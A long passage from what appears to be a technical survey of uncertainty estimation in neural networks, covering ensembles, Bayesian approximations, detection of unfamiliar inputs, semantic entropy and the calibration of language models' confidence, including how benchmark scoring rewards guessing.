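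An approximation that treats the weights as independent is usually too narrow. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so it understates the standard deviation of each weight by more than half.

Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during prediction. It runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, with different units set to zero each time, and averages the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this can serve as approximate Bayesian inference.

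The weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the developer largely sets the amount of disagreement between runs by choosing the dropout rate. For example, a unit might contribute 2.0 to a logit without dropout. With a dropout rate of 0.2 and the usual rescaling, it contributes 2.5 in 80% of runs and nothing in the rest, a standard deviation of 1.0. That spread is the same whether the network learned the weight from a hundred examples or a hundred million.

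The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves downward around the trained parameters and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature. For one parameter with a curvature of 4, the variance is 1/4. With many parameters, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with 4 million parameters would need 16 trillion entries. Developers therefore simplify the table or apply the method only to the last layer. The method is convenient because developers can apply it after training, but the fitted distribution covers only the neighborhood of one solution and leaves out others that fit the data equally well.

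Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior itself. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape in which plausible parameters lie in the valleys. The program gives the current parameters a random push, then follows the path of a frictionless ball in many small steps. These steps introduce an error in the ball's total energy. If the energy has risen by Δ, the program accepts the new position with probability e^(−Δ), or about 90% for a rise of 0.1. If it rejects the new position, it stays where it was. Over a long enough run, the time spent in each region matches its posterior probability. The method requires an enormous amount of computation because every small step needs a pass over all the training data. Faster versions use small batches of data and add noise.

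In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used hundreds of specialized processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training sets of modern networks. Gillis and Trappenberg call the result a gold-standard reference posterior. Comparisons with it showed that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the posterior they are supposed to represent. Deep ensembles came closer to the reference posterior than standard variational inference did.

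The sampled networks also predicted better on familiar data than conventionally trained networks or deep ensembles, but they did surprisingly badly under distribution shift. A better approximation to the posterior therefore does not fix the failures under shift. The posterior describes which parameters are plausible given a prior, an architecture and a training set, and all three can be uninformative or misleading about unfamiliar inputs.

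### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is the simplest of these methods. Developers train several networks, often five or ten, with the same architecture and data but different random starting parameters and a different order of examples. They average the networks' softmax outputs and measure how much they differ. Training, storing and running the ensemble takes five or ten times the computing resources needed for one network.

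In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate the main families of methods qualitatively and place deep ensembles highest overall. They attribute this to separately trained networks finding solutions in different regions of the loss landscape, whereas Laplace and most variational methods stay in one region. Ensembles whose members share most of their layers need less computation but generally give weaker uncertainty estimates. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the survey also places some distance-based single-network methods in the top group, and these need only a small fraction of the computation.

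Ensembles are not calibrated by default. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the spread among members depends on the learning rate, batch size, strength of weight decay and whether each member trains on the full data or a random resample. Developers usually choose these settings for accuracy, without considering how much disagreement they produce.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

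The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two answers. If N networks output p₁ to p_N, and p̄ is their average, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ) + I

The first part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. It equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from p̄, so it is zero only when all members predict the same distribution. Researchers commonly call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty.

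The table compares two pairs of networks with the same average prediction.

| Outputs of the two networks | Average output | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Heiss and colleagues compare the two cases to two patients who each consult several doctors. One patient's doctors give contradictory diagnoses, while the other's all say the case is too uncertain to diagnose.

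JUCAL uses the difference to calibrate ensembles. It divides all the logits by one constant, as temperature scaling does, and scales each member's distance from the average logits by a second constant. Suppose two networks favor the same answer by logit gaps of 3 and 1. Their average confidence is 0.84. Doubling their distance from the average changes the gaps to 4 and 0 and lowers the average confidence to 0.74. If both networks have a gap of 2, their confidence stays at 0.88. The second constant can therefore reduce confidence where members disagree without changing it where they agree, which a single temperature cannot do. On text classification tasks, JUCAL lowered the negative log likelihood by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods, and a JUCAL-calibrated ensemble of five could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50.

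### Does the split measure what its names promise?

Critics accept the arithmetic of the split but question whether average entropy measures noise in the data and whether mutual information measures what the network does not know.

If mutual information measured epistemic uncertainty and average entropy measured aleatoric uncertainty, mutual information should be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and average entropy should be better at predicting where human labelers disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes results in which the two did about equally well on both tasks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports that Tomov and colleagues found existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the data are truly ambiguous.

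Part of the entanglement is built into the formula. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) examines which combinations of average entropy and mutual information a finite ensemble can produce. If five networks choose between two answers and each is completely certain, the average entropy is zero and the mutual information can only be 0 bits (all agree), 0.72 bits (one disagrees) or 0.97 bits (two disagree). For the mutual information to fall between 0 and 0.72 bits, at least one network must be unsure, and its entropy then counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

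Suppose four of the networks output (1, 0) and the fifth outputs (0.9, 0.1). The average entropy is 0.094 bits and the mutual information is 0.048 bits. All the uncertainty comes from the fifth network's different output, yet the split classes two-thirds of it as aleatoric. If nine of ten networks output (1, 0) and the tenth outputs (0.9, 0.1), the epistemic share rises from 34% to 42%. The coupling affects cases where the average entropy is at most 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for five networks. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact boundary for two classes, and their numerical tests support it for more than two.

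They also trained ensembles of image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, holding back three classes to serve as unfamiliar inputs. Average entropy often detected the missing classes better than mutual information did. The larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting these classes, but the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%. The boundary explains part of this decline, since larger networks are more confident and more of their predictions fall in the region where the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part. Adding members to an ensemble raised the epistemic share. An epistemic uncertainty estimate of 0.05 bits from one ensemble is therefore not comparable with the same value from an ensemble of another size.

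#### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Suppose the true average outcome is 5, with a noise variance of 1, and every network predicts 3. Each network also learns to output a variance equal to its mean squared error, which is 1 + 2² = 5. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric variance is then 5 and its estimate of epistemic variance is 0, even though 4 of the 5 comes from the networks' failure to learn the true average.

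Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, demonstrated this on artificial data with one input. On one side of the input range, the true curve oscillates rapidly and the data have almost no noise. Their ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and greatly overestimated the noise, while its members disagreed little. The same pattern appeared with other methods and on a real data set. The objection is strong because nearly all training includes regularization, which pushes every member in the same direction, toward simpler functions.

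They also argue that an ensemble misses some of the variation it could in principle measure. A trained network depends on both the random seed and the examples in its training set, but all members of a deep ensemble share one training set. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 freshly drawn data sets, with 10 seeds for each, and compared the spread with that of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ordinary ensemble underestimated the spread, as did every other method they tested, including ensembles trained on random resamples of the data.

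Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that ensembles measure only the effect of the seed but draw a more favorable conclusion. They repeatedly reweighted the training examples at random, trained an ensemble on each version, and separated the mutual information into parts due to the data and to the seed. The seed accounted for most of it across several classification tasks. They also proved that the combined estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, so it excludes the systematic errors that concern Jiménez and colleagues. The two papers together suggest that a deep ensemble captures much of the variation between possible networks but not the error they share. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

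#### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition conflicts with measuring epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. His example amounts to two coin-flipping machines. Machine A produces fair flips, and machine B always shows the same side, but nobody knows which side. If all the training data come from machine A, the uncertainty about machine B is 1 bit, and all of it is mutual information. More flips from machine A will never reduce it, but a single flip from machine B removes it.

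Young therefore separates noise from two kinds of uncertainty, one that more of the same data would remove and one that only a different source of data would remove. The distinction matters in practice because a program that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more ordinary data may spend its whole budget on flips of machine A.

Young then made machine B show its favored side only 90% of the time. The two possibilities are now (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the true mutual information is 0.53 bits, as in the table. He trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. The training loss is lower for the hedged answer of (0.5, 0.5), so every network learned it. The ensembles' predictions therefore matched the second row of the table, although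 the first row was correct.

This result applies to networks trained over many problems of the same type, for which the best hedge is a single definite function. For a linear model with more parameters than examples, however, Young proved that the members' disagreement scales with the size of their random starting parameters. Doubling that size quadruples the variance, even if the data stay the same. Ordinary deep ensembles lie between these extremes, so neither theorem gives their error.

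Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a similar view from decision theory. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how far the entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and show that it can be very inaccurate. In the first row of the table, the estimated fall is 0.53 bits. That would be right if one of the two networks were correct, but if the true probabilities were (0.5, 0.5), the entropy would stay at 1 bit even with unlimited data. They still consider the measure useful for choosing which examples to label next, because it approximates how much the next label would reveal about the parameters.

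#### The defense

Sale and colleagues defended the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty in 2026. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), they argue that critics have found "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks", not of the distinction itself. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the stated setup, including which data, input features and types of model may change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman already wrote in 2019 that the two notions are not absolute.

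Alamri and colleagues accept the defense as long as people name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. In an experiment with known probabilities, networks with only one or two hidden units remained too uncertain even with 20,000 examples. Widening the network removed the excess uncertainty, which people would usually have attributed to noise because more data did not help. In another test, a network trained on few examples was overconfident. More data made it both more accurate and more uncertain, so a fall in uncertainty does not by itself show that a network is learning.

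Alamri and colleagues also answer an earlier criticism by Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who listed properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and showed that mutual information lacks several. For instance, complete ignorance about a coin's bias should give the highest value. But if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. Moving a range of equally likely biases from 0.45 to 0.85 down to 0.3 to 0.7 also lowers the mutual information from 0.043 to 0.039 bits, although the range is just as wide. They reply that both results follow from scoring forecasts by the negative log likelihood, which makes a given difference in probability matter more near 0 and 1. Scoring by squared error instead gives a measure based on variance, which does not change when the range moves.

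The defense shows that the distinction is coherent once someone has stated the setup. It does not justify the common practice of computing mutual information from an ensemble and reporting it as the model's epistemic uncertainty. The two sides agree on this more than their titles suggest, since Young also concludes that reducibility depends on which data one may collect.

Some researchers have looked for conditions under which the split would be correct. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) considers models that output a mixture of distributions, as an ensemble does. Suppose a model outputs the mixture in the first row of the table for many different inputs. The model is higher-order calibrated if half of those inputs have true probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9). The paper proves that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then matches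 the true average over those inputs.

Checking this requires more than one label for each input. With single labels, each answer should occur half the time in both rows of the table. Two independent labels for the same input should agree 82% of the time in the first row and 50% in the second. For some measures of entropy, two labels per input are enough to guarantee a correct split. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) responds to Jiménez and colleagues by arguing that a model that meets a related condition can be trusted locally, even if no estimate can capture all epistemic uncertainty. Most data sets have only one label per input, so developers can rarely test either condition.

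### Evidential networks

An evidential network is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. It outputs the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, instead of a single set. The predicted probability of answer k is αₖ / S, where S is the sum of the parameters and represents the amount of evidence. With three possible answers, parameters of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both predict one-third for each, but the probabilities could be almost anything in the first case and are almost certainly close to equal in the second.

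The method takes no more computation than an ordinary classifier, but the training data don't determine S. The probability that a Dirichlet distribution assigns to one observed label is αₖ / S, which is the same for parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100). Training on data with one label per input can therefore determine the ratios of the parameters but not their total. Some evidential losses are lower for one total than another, but that difference comes from the form of the loss or an added penalty. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues (2022) that minimizing a loss in this way does not favor faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues summarize later analyses in which the penalty largely determined the reported value. At best, these values can rank inputs from less to more uncertain, and they do not support a statement such as "the network has seen the equivalent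 of 300 examples like this one".

### Distance from the training data

Far from its training data, a ReLU classifier can grow ever more confident because the gap between its logits keeps widening, as Hein and colleagues proved. Uncertainty about the last layer's weights can stop this rise. Suppose a gap of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 1, because the posterior allows a range of weights. At ten times the distance the gap is 5, which alone would give a confidence of 0.993, but its standard deviation is 10. For a gap with mean m and variance v, a standard approximation to the average confidence is

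confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

This gives a confidence of 0.60 for the nearer input and 0.69 for the farther one, and the confidence never exceeds 0.69 however far the input moves. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this remedy to Kristiadi and colleagues (2020). The remedy prevents extreme confidence for distant inputs but does not lower the confidence to 0.5.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that makes nearby inputs likely to have similar outputs, so its uncertainty depends directly on distance from the training data. With one noise-free training example, a starting variance of 1 and a common choice of similarity function, the variance at distance d from the example is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.9999 at 3ℓ. Spectral-normalized Gaussian processes use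 an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer of a deep network.

Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how similar two images are, so the output layer compares inputs using the network's internal features. But a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may give a bicycle nearly the same features as a cat, since its training never required it to separate them. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, it also helps prevent layers from giving different inputs nearly the same features.

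Feature-density methods leave the classifier as it is and model where the training features lie. The Mahalanobis method fits a normal distribution to each class's features and computes

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the new input's list of features, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An input that lies 3 units from the average in each has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10, because a deviation of 3 is unusual for one feature and ordinary for the other. A simpler method just measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

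In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) compared several detectors of unfamiliar inputs on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers, images from 50 other classes, and pure noise. Ray measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

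| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-member deep ensemble | 0.883 |
| ODIN, which adjusts the temperature and slightly alters the input | 0.887 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.897 |
| Ray's method, based on Mahalanobis distance | 0.948 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison because Ray's method includes a final stage trained on 5,000 house-number images, and the test includes other house-number images. The first three rows are more comparable. In them, one network with a distance measure can match an ensemble that needs five times as much computation, though the gaps are too small to establish a ranking from one study. The best features for classification are not necessarily the best for recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Ray found that a training penalty which packs each class's features tightly around their center improved accuracy but lowered the detection score from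 0.948 to 0.937.

Distance from the training data is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. A classifier can be systematically wrong about inputs close to the training data, and an unusual photograph of a cat can be easy to classify even if it lies far away. Jiménez and colleagues add that distance methods do not account for the model's bias.

### Why likelihood can fail

A generative model learns the probability distribution of its inputs, so it can be used to reject new images that have a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this method can fail completely. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

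This failure can occur even when the model has learned the distribution of familiar images exactly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in familiar images these numbers were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Under a model that had learned this distribution, the log likelihood of an image would be a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. Now consider smoother images with the same mean but a variance of 0.25. Each value would lower the log likelihood by 0.125 on average instead of 0.5, so the log likelihood of a smoother image would be higher by an average of 3,072 × 0.375 = 1,152. A uniform gray image of zeros would have the highest likelihood, even though the model would almost never generate one.

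Likelihood here is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. The gray image has the highest density, but it is a single point, and nearly all the probability lies in the region of images with ordinary variation. Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect in real models to the same cause, since the house-number images have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images but vary less.

A detector could instead reject images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. In the artificial example, the log likelihoods of familiar images have a standard deviation of only about 39, so a difference of 1,152 would be easy to detect. The test still fails for any unfamiliar image whose likelihood falls in the normal range.

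### When detection cannot be learned

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training method could solve the problem in general. A detector must classify familiar inputs correctly and reject unfamiliar ones, but it trains only on familiar examples. If a share a of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, the overall error is

(1 − a) × error on familiar inputs + a × error on unfamiliar inputs

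Detection counts as learnable if some training method approaches the lowest error its family of detectors can achieve as the training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. The method has no access to a or to the unfamiliar data. Learnability therefore requires that a single detector can come as close as desired to the lowest possible error on both kinds of input at once.

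Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data breaks this condition. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector that accepts everything up to 1 makes no errors on familiar inputs but is wrong on half of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that accepts only inputs below 0.5 is wrong on half of the familiar inputs but makes no errors on unfamiliar ones. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the detectors' overall error rates are 0.05 and 0.45, respectively. If 90% are unfamiliar, the rates are 0.45 and 0.05. The training data are identical in both situations, so no training method can choose the better detector in each.

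Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for cases where the data may otherwise have any distribution, there is no limit on how many different inputs the detectors can accept as familiar, and the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), so it cannot draw every boundary that might be needed. They also proved that detection is learnable in some cases. In one, the number of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap, and the family contains essentially every possible detector. Others restrict which distributions can occur, so that the family is certain to contain a suitable detector. A high score on house numbers and noise supports using a detector on similar inputs, but using it on all unfamiliar inputs requires an assumption about what they will be.

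## How language models express uncertainty

A language model's answer can run to many tokens, and softmax supplies a probability only for each token in turn. Anyone who wants a confidence for the whole answer has to derive it some other way. Researchers use four main methods:

- They multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
- They ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase.
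- They sample several answers to the same question and measure how well these agree.
- They train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

Evaluators can measure stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers through any chat window, although sampling ten answers takes ten times the computation of one. Token probabilities are available only if the developer discloses them. A probe requires the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers. In P(True), a hybrid method from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, evaluators show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

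### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

Token probabilities combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to phrase them. If a model gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.57 bits, more than for a fair coin, even though all three answers name the same city.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate the two by computing entropy over meanings:

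1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gave the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose five samples came out like this:

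| Sampled answer | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | G12C | 0.20 |
| It targets KRAS G12C. | G12C | 0.12 |
| Sotorasib inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS. | G12C | 0.08 |
| KRAS G12D | G12D | 0.06 |
| The target is KRAS G12D. | G12D | 0.04 |

The two meanings have total probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. Treating all five answers as different would give 2.10 bits. If the developer doesn't disclose probabilities, evaluators can instead count the answers with each meaning, which gives shares of 3/5 and 2/5 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues replace an answer's total log probability with its average per token, because long answers would otherwise look less certain. They concede that this step has little theoretical justification.

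Tests of semantic entropy used models from 2023, such as Llama 2, and ten samples per question. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. A version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the full one.

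Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into individual claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

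Semantic entropy detects only errors that change from sample to sample. If a model has learned a common misconception, all its samples may repeat it and the entropy will be zero, just as an ensemble's disagreement is zero when every member makes the same mistake. The method can also group answers too finely. In one case it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, which raised the entropy even though the difference didn't matter.

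Semantic entropy can also overstate a model's uncertainty when a question has several right answers, because samples that give different right answers are counted as disagreement. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 model rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six, while the confidence computed from semantic entropy fell from 60.8 to 45.2 on a scale of 100.

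### How later training changed calibration

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that base models, which have had only pretraining, were fairly well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed a similar result for the pretrained model, but calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Both results are now dated, but they are still the usual starting point for explaining why the models people talk to are overconfident.

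Pretraining favors calibration because it minimizes the negative log likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule. But calibration does not prevent hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can be perfectly calibrated by assigning equal probability to 365 dates, but any date sampled from that distribution is almost certainly wrong.

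Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the claim in their title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They also noted that training after pretraining reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave a more general version of the theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem sets no such minimum for national capitals, which training texts repeat constantly and which models rarely get wrong.

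### Confidence stated in words

Evaluators can ask a model to state its confidence as a number or to choose from a scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a ten-step scale in its prompt, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using a publicly preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

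These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built a set called LifeEval in which they could vary difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and current age, a model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

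Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people, and it arises whenever confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. Confidence varied more with difficulty in the five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. The two groups made almost equally good predictions, so the difference lay in their confidence. The other six also rounded more, and 91% of their stated figures were multiples of 5%.

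A model's stated confidences can also contradict each other. If exactly one of four options is right, the probabilities should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals of 198% to 315%, depending on how confidence was asked for, when the conversation presented each option as the model's own answer. When the same options came from the user, the totals were 135% to 243%. Attributing an answer to the user reduces the overconfidence, but much of it remains.

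These confidence scores can still help tell right answers from wrong ones even when they are too high on average, because adding 0.1 to every score leaves their ranking unchanged. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five models on three sets of questions. Accuracy was lower for smaller models and more specialized questions, but the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well.

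Stated confidence may even rank answers better than agreement does. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave the same 100 trivia questions to models from two families. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. This is the opposite of what the 2024 results suggest, but it rests on just 17 wrong answers, and three extra samples give a coarse score. The more informative finding is that all the samples agreed on six of those 17 wrong answers.

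Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same fixed answers using reworded but equivalent prompts. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. In a program that accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8, this would change 4% to 9% of the decisions. A developer who sets such a threshold has to keep the prompt's wording fixed.

### What a trained probe learns

A probe typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The developer fits the weights using questions for which they already know whether the model was right. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe performed worse on questions from a different data set.

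Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a probe on the last layer together with a small set of added weights inside the network, and tested it on topics absent from the training questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The comparison changes both the training and the way confidence is measured, so some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

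They then asked what the probe had learned to measure. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. The two measures can differ enormously. If a model gives a wrong option 0.97 and each of three others 0.01, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

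On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high when it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, but the medical ones came from different specialties. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training data.

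Outside its training domain, a probe of this kind provides roughly the same information as repeated sampling but needs only one run, and it misses the same errors. Yax and colleagues argue that missing these errors may be unavoidable, because a network may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. The models they tested were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length could behave differently.

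### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through later training partly because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while answering "I don't know" scores 0, so a model does best by always answering. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

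A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the chance of being right, p, must be above the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. With a 70% chance of being right, the expected scores at these thresholds are 0.4, −0.2 and −2.0.

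The choice of score can change which of two models ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Each declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1 point, it would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini would score −0.05.

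Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. They tested the effect with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice, and a further call to the same model checks whether the two answers agree. If they don't, the system abstains. The table gives the average score per question on SimpleQA in February 2026.

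| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but improves its score under the stated penalty. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, since the prompt stated the scoring rule. The researchers used default settings and did not equalize costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best.

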